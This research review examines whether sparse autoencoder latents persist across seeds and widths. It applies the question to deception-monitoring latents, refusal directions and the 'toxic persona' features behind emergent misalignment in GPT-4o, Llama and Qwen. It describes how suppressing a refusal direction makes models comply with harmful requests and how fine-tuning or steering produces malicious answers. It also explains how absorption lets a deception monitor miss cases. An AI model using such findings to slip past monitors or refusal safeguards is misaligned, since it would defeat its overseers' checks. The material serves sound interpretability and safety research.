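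Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents in their Pythia SAEs had no match in any other seed, while Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency was nearly useless for predicting stability across seeds, and no better than chance in GPT-2. The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues excluded any latent that fired less than about once in 13,000 tokens. Frequency seems to matter little above that cutoff, but their results don't cover the rarer latents below it. Even the unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment fired well above the cutoff, at about once in 550 tokens on average.

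In one test on synthetic data, SAEs also missed many of the rarer features. *Sanity Checks* gave 3,200 known features very different frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. The SAEs had one latent per feature. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other architectures recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the uneven frequencies caused that architecture's failure.

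Reappearance probability is measured by taking a latent from one SAE and checking whether others contain it, so the published figures exclude features too rare for any run to find. None of these experiments reports the stability of latents that are both rare and abstract, and GPT-2 and the small Pythia models may not represent deception or hidden goals at all. The existing data doesn't support using either the 52% share of stable latents or the near-zero overlap of the rarest ones to estimate the stability of a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens and has a convincing label about deceiving the user. Estimating that would require retraining SAEs on text where the behaviour occurs often enough for them to learn it.

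## Experiments that change the dictionary size

Nobody knows the right width for an SAE, so a claim about a deception latent shouldn't depend on whether the SAE has 16,000 or 131,000 latents. A wider SAE has room for rarer features and finer distinctions, so some latents would change even if training were perfect.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. The larger SAEs showed feature splitting, with latents for particular kinds of mathematics where smaller SAEs had latents for mathematical text in general. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. In a January 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the team wrote that splitting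 made it less surprising that they had no clear evidence of having found the "true features".

Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Someone who finds both latents has the whole feature. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent, added another latent, and checked whether the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. The score rose by that much for "L" but not for "N".

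Feature absorption is harder to notice. The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" is latent 6510 in a 16,000-latent SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, and it has an F1 score of 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that word. Its direction has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced Gemma's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing it after deleting its "starts with S" component had no significant effect, so the reduction came from that component.

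The incentive for absorption comes from sparsity. Suppose a general feature has direction p and strength x, and a specific feature that never occurs without it has direction c and strength y. Then

xp + yc = (x − y)p + y(p + c)

The left side uses one latent for each feature. The right side uses a general latent with value x − y and a specific latent that also writes the general direction. When x and y are equal, the general latent is off, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. If y is larger than x, the right side doesn't work, because x − y is negative and latent values can't be negative.

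Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features, each with strength one. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the general latent kept exactly the right direction but stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. Comparing decoder directions would therefore show no change in the general latent. It could also lead to the specific latent being counted as a second copy of the general one, because the specific latent's direction, p + c, has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent's direction, p.

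The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only when the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. They warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to detect every instance of a behaviour such as deception.

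### A split that single-latent tests miss

Suppose a small SAE has a "deception" latent with direction p, and a larger SAE has three mutually perpendicular latents c₁, c₂ and c₃ in its place, with

p = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/√3

As in the earlier example of a recurring subspace, each cosine is 1/√3, or 0.58, so a search for single matches would report that the deception latent has disappeared. A joint test instead measures how much of p's squared length lies in the subspace that the three latents span:

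(p · c₁)² + (p · c₂)² + (p · c₃)² = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1

The new latents contain the old direction completely. Whether the single-latent test notices depends only on how many there are:

| New latents | Cosine of each with the old one | Single match at 0.7? | Captured jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | 0.58 | No | 100% |
| 7 | 0.38 | No | 100% |

Real split latents usually overlap. If n latents all have a cosine of s with one another, and the old latent is their average, its cosine with each is

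√((1 + (n − 1)s) / n)

In replies to comments on their blog post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask reported that a weekday latent in a 768-latent SAE on GPT-2 split into latents for individual days in a 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday latent was close to the average of the day latents. With seven day latents, each would match the weekday latent only if their pairwise cosine similarity were at least about 0.4.

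A large enough group of latents will pass the joint test for any direction. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 linearly independent latents can be combined to produce any deception latent's direction, whether or not that latent really tracks deception. Researchers need to limit the size of the group in advance and check how well a group chosen the same way reproduces random directions. The test also compares only directions. Even if the three latents can be combined to produce p, they might not activate on some of the text that activated the old latent.

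### Novel latents and reconstruction latents

*SAE stitching*, the method Leask and colleagues used to choose the 0.7 cutoff, also shows what the extra latents in a wider SAE are for. They took eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and inserted latents from a larger one into a smaller one:

new reconstruction = ĥ + zⱼdⱼ

where ĥ is the smaller SAE's output and zⱼdⱼ is the contribution of latent j from the larger SAE. A fall in the error means that the latent added something new, and a rise means that it duplicated what was already there.

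Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort latents by cosine. A latent is *novel* if its highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and otherwise it is a *reconstruction latent*. The blog post gives the full count for inserting each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent one:

| Type | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
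| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Low similarity reliably indicates new information, but high similarity is a weaker sign of redundancy, because nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask call the similarity threshold somewhat arbitrary.

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

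These results show that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Only 57% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller one, compared with 94% when the SAEs were the same size, and the seed can't explain a difference that large. The error also kept falling up to the largest SAE, from 1.21 at 49,152 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, so even that one may be incomplete. A complete dictionary could still exist at some greater width.

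Reconstruction latents must replace latents in the smaller SAE rather than be added to them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with the larger SAE's. Most swaps increased the error slightly, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and swapping the rest, they went step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. The method also worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, at a cosine threshold of 0.4.

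In some groups, contrary to the usual picture of splitting, one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had merged them. The earlier example of coloured shapes predicts this, since a "red triangle" latent there replaces the "red" and "triangle" latents.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

If wide SAEs merge simpler features, their latents should be separable into those features. Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data is the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction.

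*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by Bussmann, Pearce and Leask on the same work, shows how a latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents. The numbers are the strengths of the meta-latents.

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
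| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The pattern also held in a test of 1,000 latents. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so the test shows that the meta-latents of a latent such as Einstein fit it better than an unrelated topic, but not that they could distinguish Einstein from Newton.

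The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be noise, or it could be specific to Einstein, in which case the latent is partly a combination of meta-latents and partly something new. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask don't claim that meta-latents are the indivisible units of the model's computation, and they suspect that meta-latents are about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

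The meta-latents also resembled latents in a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from small SAEs and retraining its encoder made its reconstructions only slightly worse. Yet the closest latent to "Einstein" in the 3,072-latent SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.39. Stitching would therefore classify "Einstein" as novel, even though the meta-SAE decomposes it largely into directions that the smaller SAE already had. A latent classified as novel may thus be a new combination of old directions. The top five latents in the smaller SAE would capture about 63% of the squared length of the "Einstein" direction if they were perpendicular, but probably capture less because two of them are about science and so are likely to overlap.

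Splitting showed the same structure. In the 24,576-latent SAE, a latent for the word "talk" used a single meta-latent for talking or speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into seven latents, including ones for "talk" as a noun and at the start of a sentence. All the examples in the post kept the original meta-latent, and most added others. The broad direction persisted as a component of the narrower latents, even where no latent represented it alone.

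### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view, that there is a fixed set of atoms and that wider SAEs find more of them. Their theory starts from the assumption that every representation is an exact sum of a few atoms from a list of M,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where at most K of the strengths zᵢ(x) are above zero. They prove that if all combinations of atoms occur with enough variety, no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly unless it is larger or sometimes needs at least twice as many active latents.

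Real SAEs are too small to contain all the atoms, so the more useful result is the *recovery principle*. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active. Sort the atoms from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom after the first m. An SAE with m latents must recover atom i, in both direction and firing pattern, if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the SAE recovers a longer and longer list of atoms, starting with the most common. The proof needs several conditions:

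- The SAE's sparsity limit equals K, the number of atoms an input can contain.
- Training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss for that width.
- Small groups of atoms, and of latents, are distinct enough to tell apart, in the sense of the restricted isometry property.
- Every atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom, and strengths vary continuously.

The principle allows seeds to disagree, since only atoms above the cutoff have to recur. But the guarantee is weak. T(m) is the average number of active atoms per input that are outside the top m. Even if C were 1, an atom present in 1% of inputs would be certain to appear only if the average input had fewer than 0.01 active atoms outside the top m. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the width, so a 131,072-latent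 SAE would be certain to recover only about 360. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues think a stronger version should be provable.

A feature that implies another, as "dog" implies "pet", violates the last condition. Peng and colleagues prove separately that, in families with one parent and two children, a wide enough SAE recovers the firing patterns of all three. Their result differs from the work on absorption because the assumptions differ. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, parent and child always have the same strength, so the parent latent can switch off completely. Peng and colleagues let the strengths vary freely, and the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which makes exact absorption impossible. Nobody has established which assumption better describes a concept like deception in a real model.

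The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in small SAEs should have matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both datasets. A broad latent may disappear at intermediate widths but should return at larger ones, alongside its narrower versions. An earlier version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026), also predicted that different models would share features.

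### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. It doesn't converse or act, so the experiments don't include steering and there is no behaviour to explain.

One study trained TopK SAEs at nine widths, using about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. It raised k with the width, from 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents to 64 for those with 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. It matched each SAE's latents one-to-one with those of each larger SAE, using a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, and called a latent *persistent* if it had a match in every larger SAE. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches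 in all five larger SAEs. Matching by firing pattern instead of decoder direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%, respectively.

Control runs on Gemini help to separate the effect of width from those of seed and sparsity:

| Width | Match in a same-width SAE with a new seed | Match in every larger SAE | Match in every larger SAE, with this SAE's k set to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
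| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 512 latents, changing the seed had little effect but enlarging the dictionary had a large one, so width clearly mattered. At 32,768, nearly half the latents had no match even in another SAE of the same width, and requiring matches in both larger SAEs lowered the share with matches by only six points, so most of the apparent effect of width at this size could be due to the seed. Starting the smaller SAE from another seed barely changed how many of its latents persisted, so a shared starting point doesn't explain these matches, though it might explain those in Gemma Scope.

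The last column shows that the headline figure depends partly on the choice of k. Nemotron's figure at 4,096 latents fell less, from 69.4% to 63.6%. More than half the latents still persisted in both models, which is good evidence that widening an SAE doesn't simply replace its old latents with finer ones.

Common latents were much more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, how often a latent was strongly active predicted whether it persisted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency was a poor predictor of stability across seeds, but they had excluded the rarest latents. Of the two results, the one on embedding models is less encouraging for safety work.

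The prediction about different training text also held. SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26% to 59% of their directions across five mixtures of training data. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Without a comparison between seeds at this width, it is unclear how much of the SAEs' shortfall from 100% comes from the data.

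#### Broad features that disappear and return

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single latent that detected it best. Average F1 scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of the hierarchies, from broad to narrow. The SAEs reliably detected continents only when the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" rather than the city's name alone.

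In the Gemini SAEs, the latent for words starting with "a" changed as predicted. The table shows how often it fired on words starting with each of three letter pairs.

| Width | k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each mixed with some of the general "a" direction. The general "a" latent remained but did not fire on most words starting with those letters. Its direction had hardly changed. The "a" component had a weight of 0.91 in the smallest SAE and 0.92 in the middle one, so matching latents by direction would not detect this failure.

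Peng and colleagues' theoretical example of pets shows how cosine similarity can make a latent appear to persist when it doesn't. An SAE with one latent does best by learning a blend of "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog". With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires on both animals. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. The blended latent from the first SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each latent in the second and 0.82 with "pet" in the third. It therefore appears to persist at every dictionary size, even though the two-latent SAE has no general pet detector.

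The increase in width may not explain why the "a" latent came back, because k also rose from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs k = 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. The dip and recovery therefore aren't clean evidence that broad features return as SAEs get wider.

### Where the two accounts conflict

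Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Leask and colleagues count how many latents in the larger SAE are new, while Peng and colleagues count how many latents in the smaller SAE persist in the larger one. Both figures can be high at once. The 2,974 persistent latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE would match only about 2% of the latents in the largest SAE, so many of the rest could be new. Both groups agree that small SAEs miss information.

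Leask et al. and Peng et al. disagree about what the new latents in wider SAEs represent. Leask et al. expect wider SAEs to keep producing latents for combinations such as "Einstein", because one latent for a combination replaces several for its parts. Peng et al. expect combinations to break up into atoms if k, the number of active latents per input, is large enough. The GPT-2 SAEs don't rule this out, because their average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. Peng et al. would say that was too few to represent "Einstein" by its parts.

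Decomposing latents can't settle the dispute, because it works in both directions. Peng and colleagues took a latent from their 4,096-latent SAE that activated on several senses of "transform", including electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Seventeen latents from their largest SAE captured 95% of that latent's squared length. By a rough calculation, 17 chosen from an equally large set of random directions would capture only about a tenth, so the result is strong by the standard of a joint test. They take it as evidence that the small SAE's latent is a mixture of atoms. But the meta-SAE decomposed large-SAE latents into components resembling a small SAE's latents. Two dictionaries for the same activations can often be expressed in terms of each other, and that doesn't show which of them, if either, the model uses.

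Chanin and colleagues provide the closest evidence from a language model that generates text. They also studied first letters, but in Gemma's residual stream, where absorption was higher in the 65,000-latent SAEs than in the 16,000-latent ones. They agree with Peng and colleagues that more active latents reduce absorption. However, in SAEs with many active latents, the first-letter latents tended to fire on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones, so allowing more active latents may replace missed cases with false alarms. F1 scores were best with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

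#### An experiment that would decide

Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. A decisive test would train SAEs on a chat model's residual stream at several widths, perhaps from 16,384 to a million latents. It would try several values of k at every width instead of raising both together. Each combination would need several seeds, and the wider SAEs would need longer training, since overlap between seeds also falls as dictionaries grow. The training text would have to include many examples of the model deceiving people in different ways.

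The researchers would then look for one latent that fires on all the kinds of deception and measure its recall and false alarms on new examples. If Peng and colleagues are right, then at some value of k the wide SAEs should have a broad latent that keeps firing on every kind of deception as the width increases further, and that recurs across seeds. The latents for particular kinds of deception should also lose their shared component. In the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, though k also doubled. If Leask and colleagues are right, wider SAEs should keep producing combinations at every useful value of k, and a meta-SAE should keep breaking them into familiar parts.

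### A broad "deception" latent as width grows

Neither group studied a deception latent, but their accounts lead to different expectations.

| Dictionary | If Peng and colleagues are right | If Leask and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Small | One latent for deception in general, if deception is common enough in the training text | Perhaps a general latent, in a dictionary that misses other relevant features |
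| Medium | Latents for particular kinds, such as lying about facts or hiding an action, and possibly none that covers them all | Narrower latents, some of which combine deception with a topic such as finance |
| Large, with enough active latents | The general latent returns and stays, alongside the narrow ones | More combinations, with no width at which the list is final |

The first column depends heavily on how often deception occurs in the training text. If the relevant atom is active in one token out of 100,000, the recovery principle guarantees a latent for it only when the omitted atoms together are active even less often. An SAE that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained is unlikely to meet that condition. A very wide SAE might still find the atom, as the simulated ones often did, but the theory does not guarantee it, even at 131,072 latents.

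With absorption, the general latent may keep the same direction and top examples at every width, while more specific latents activate in its place on more of its cases. A search by direction or label would suggest that the latent had persisted, but a monitor that reads only that latent would catch fewer kinds of deception as the SAE got wider. Similarly, in Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs with far too small a k kept many of their directions across widths but not their firing patterns. Whether a deception latent survives a change of width therefore depends mainly on which deceptive texts still activate it.

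## Case studies of refusal and harmful-persona features

The retraining experiments give averages over thousands of latents, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Refusal and harmful personas are more direct test cases, because several groups have searched for the latents behind them in different models and dictionaries. Their findings can repeat in three ways:

- *The same latent.* A retrained SAE on the same model has a latent with nearly the same direction and firing pattern.
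- *A similar label.* An SAE on another model has a latent with a similar description. Nobody can compare the two directions by cosine, because the models have different activation spaces.
- *The same effect.* Changing the chosen latents changes behaviour in the same way, whichever latents they are.

Only the first tests whether a latent depends on the configuration of its SAE.

### One refusal direction and many latents

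*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Researchers can compute the direction without an SAE, so it doesn't depend on an SAE's training seed or dictionary size and can serve as a fixed reference for SAE latents.

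Several latents can combine to produce a single direction, as with the split deception latent described earlier. Three SAE studies have looked for the latents involved in refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched two models with public SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a case study of refusal in Qwen3. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3 declines questions it can't answer.

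| Study | Model | Layer | Width | Selection method | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | All; reference direction from layer 15 | About 70,000 | Closeness to the refusal direction, then estimated effect on the answer's first token | 20 per set, 7 common to all kinds of harm |
| Yeo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All; reference direction from layer 11 | 32,768 | As above | 20 per set, 10 common to all kinds of harm |
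| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | Qwen3 | One target layer | 16,000 or 65,000 (1.7B model) | How often and how strongly a latent fires on one example of a refusal | A ranked list of candidates |
| Kazei | Qwen3 1.7B | Last | 32,768 | Closeness to a probe's direction, and difference in firing between refusals and wrong answers | 7 |

#### Latents common to all kinds of harm

Yeo and colleagues selected a set of 20 latents for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every set. Intervening on these common latents affected refusal much more than intervening on the latents specific to one category.

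The category-specific latents seem to detect harm and help activate the common latents. Suppressing them reduced the common latents' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random latents. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm and refusal separately.

None of the common latents is likely to be the refusal direction itself. Their cosine with that direction was about 0.23, far above chance but well below the usual threshold of 0.7. It would take about 19 latents with that cosine, all perpendicular to each other, to build the whole direction. This is a rough guide, because the latents come from many layers and the reference direction comes from one.

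A search by automated label could easily have missed these latents. Several respond to text that urges caution or requires approval, and one Llama latent's label is about safety and suitability in the use of products. Yeo and colleagues also ranked all latents by estimated effect, without first restricting the search to those near the refusal direction. The top Gemma latents in that ranking were often about creativity or programming syntax and had little influence on refusal. Two groups using different search methods could therefore report different refusal latents from the same SAE.

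The common latents were useful for detection. The researchers trained one classifier on them and another on the full activations, using only plainly worded requests, then tested whether each could distinguish openly harmful requests from disguised ones that the model had answered. The classifier trained on the latents was right 86% of the time on Gemma and 75% on Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for the one trained on full activations. Such a monitor can work even if no single latent is a natural unit of the model, as long as the latents work together as a set.

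#### Latents for tone and phrasing

The Qwen3 case study selects its latents from a single example, in which the model apologises and declines to help with hacking. It reports that these latents can steer Qwen3 models towards refusal, counting an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Since both the selection and the scoring rely on the wording of a refusal, a latent for apologetic language could pass both steps without representing a decision to refuse.

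Kazei's results show that this concern is realistic. When Qwen3 1.7B is asked about events after its training data ends, it either makes up an answer or begins with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict which it would do from the activation just before the first word. The SAE broke the probe's direction into seven latents for tone and phrasing, including hedging, official-sounding deference, politeness, first-person speech and apology, and one of the seven promotes the word "as".

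Only the "as" latent had a demonstrated causal effect. Adding its direction made a refusal opening the most likely next token on all 30 questions that the model had got wrong. But a judge model classified only about a third of the complete answers as refusals, because the steered model often opened with "As of" and then answered the question. Checking only the opening words would have greatly overstated how often steering produced a refusal. Forcing those words without changing the activations produced refusals at about the same rate. The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction never produced an apology.

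The "as" latent also fired on 49% of wrong answers, so its activity alone is poor evidence that the model is about to refuse. The SAE explained only half the variance in these activations, and Kazei warns that feature splitting and absorption may have affected which latents appeared.

#### Different directions with the same effect

Kazei compared three directions that all steer towards a refusal opening: the probe's, the "as" latent's, and one found by directly maximising the probability of such an opening. The angles between them range from 50 to 81 degrees (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16), so no pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Random directions of the same length had little effect at moderate strengths, so the steering isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Two SAEs could therefore each contain a latent that steers towards refusal, and a matching test could still fail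 to pair them.

Something similar may hold for harmful requests. Kazei reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions for safety refusal that are far from parallel. Nobody has shown whether the direction for declining unanswerable questions is the same as the one for declining harmful requests, so the seven tone latents are not evidence for or against the common latents in Gemma and Llama.

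The three studies don't agree on a single refusal latent. They suggest that refusal involves a set of latents, but the sets differ, which could be due to differences in model, layer, SAE or type of refusal. The evidence for the refusal direction is stronger. However, Yeo and colleagues used that direction to choose their candidate latents, so the latents' closeness to it isn't independent confirmation.

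Qwen3 1.7B is a natural model for testing whether a refusal latent persists, because two groups have trained residual-stream SAEs on it, one using the base model and the other the chat model. Finding matching refusal latents in both groups' SAEs would be good evidence of persistence. If no match were found, the latent might not persist across SAEs, or the base and chat models might simply differ.

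### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

The best-known persona latent comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used an SAE to look for the cause.

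They trained one TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The training text was 136 billion tokens from the model's own pre-training data. They then narrowed the latents down in three steps:

1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
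2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment at that limit.

The strongest of the ten was latent #10, numbered for its rank in the first step, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity separated such prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get around the model's safeguards with 0.93.

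#### What steering with it did

Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The effect was fairly specific, since the latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. A latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

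Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice activates the persona. Steering the original model towards the persona made the bad advice easier to predict in every dataset and nearly all the good advice harder to predict. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore rewards the model for activating the persona, which then affects its answers on other subjects.

In the main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Its activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the standard evaluation detected no misalignment. But low activity doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Some models trained on human-written data gave a mixture of incoherent and misaligned answers without much activity in the latent, and Wang and colleagues think these models had a different problem.

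#### One SAE

Wang and colleagues used many datasets and ran each main fine-tuning experiment with three random seeds, but none of these runs varied the SAE. Their appendix on SAE training describes only one SAE, and they do not report a match for the toxic persona latent in another dictionary.

By a rough calculation, the average latent in this SAE was active about 4 million times during training (64 active latents per token × 136 billion tokens ÷ 2.1 million latents). The figure is almost the same for the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which only about half of the latents were stable. The same share can't be assumed for this SAE, which was trained on a different model and has a dictionary 128 times as large. Still, its long training run is no reason to assume that any particular latent would reappear if the SAE were retrained.

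Four of the other nine latents concern some kind of sarcasm: sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech, sarcasm in fiction, and descriptions of what not to do. Their directions are more similar to one another than to those of the other latents in the group, but not similar enough to be duplicates. This could be feature splitting, in which case a smaller dictionary might have a single sarcasm latent, and a retrained dictionary might divide sarcasm differently. There could also be latents similar to the toxic persona latent, which the search would have missed if their activity rose less.

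### Persona latents in Llama and Qwen

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, partially replicated the result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its author did most of the work in May 2025, before learning of OpenAI's similar study, so the similarities between the two are better evidence than they would be in a planned replication.

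The BatchTopK SAEs had 131,072 latents, one sixteenth as many as OpenAI's, and were trained on 500 million chat-model activations from a mixture of ordinary text, chats and a little misaligned text. The author fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and measured how its average activation shifted just before the answer began. For each model, the author then chose by hand ten of the 200 latents closest to this shift, using automated labels and a quick steering test on 32 two-choice questions.

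At layer 11 of Llama, one latent responds to prompts that ask the model to play an evil character, and steering with it produced fantasies of mass destruction. Another responds to requests to behave as the opposite of a normal assistant. The ten latents at layer 15 of Qwen include ones for sarcasm, fictional villains and cruelty. Removing the ten latents from each misaligned model reduced the share of misaligned answers but didn't bring it to zero.

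The themes are clearly similar to those in GPT-4o, but there is no obvious one-to-one match. OpenAI describes the toxic persona latent as covering toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. Llama has separate latents for discriminatory speech, abusive relationships and evil characters. Any of these three might be the counterpart, or the Llama SAE might divide the same content differently. Selecting latents by hand also makes agreement more likely, because anyone who picks ten interesting latents out of 200 after a model turns malicious will probably include some about evil characters.

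Unexpectedly, the same latents also became more active in the control model, which was fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than in the model trained on bad advice. The author suggests, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. If so, increased activity in a persona latent isn't by itself a sign of misalignment.

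### Blocking a set of persona latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether a model can learn a narrow task without becoming misaligned if training prevents certain latents from changing. They used a 131,000-latent SAE at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and a selection process close to OpenAI's, and ended up with 20 latents. Some become more active as the model grows misaligned (the set K⁺) and others become less active (K⁻). During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for changes in the harmful direction:

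penalty = Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² over K⁻

Here zₖ is the latent's value in the model being trained and zₖ⁰ is its value in the original. Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned after training on bad financial advice. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. At one setting, it reduced misalignment by 93% on average over six subjects and raised incoherence by less than three percentage points. Penalising 20 random latents had no such effect.

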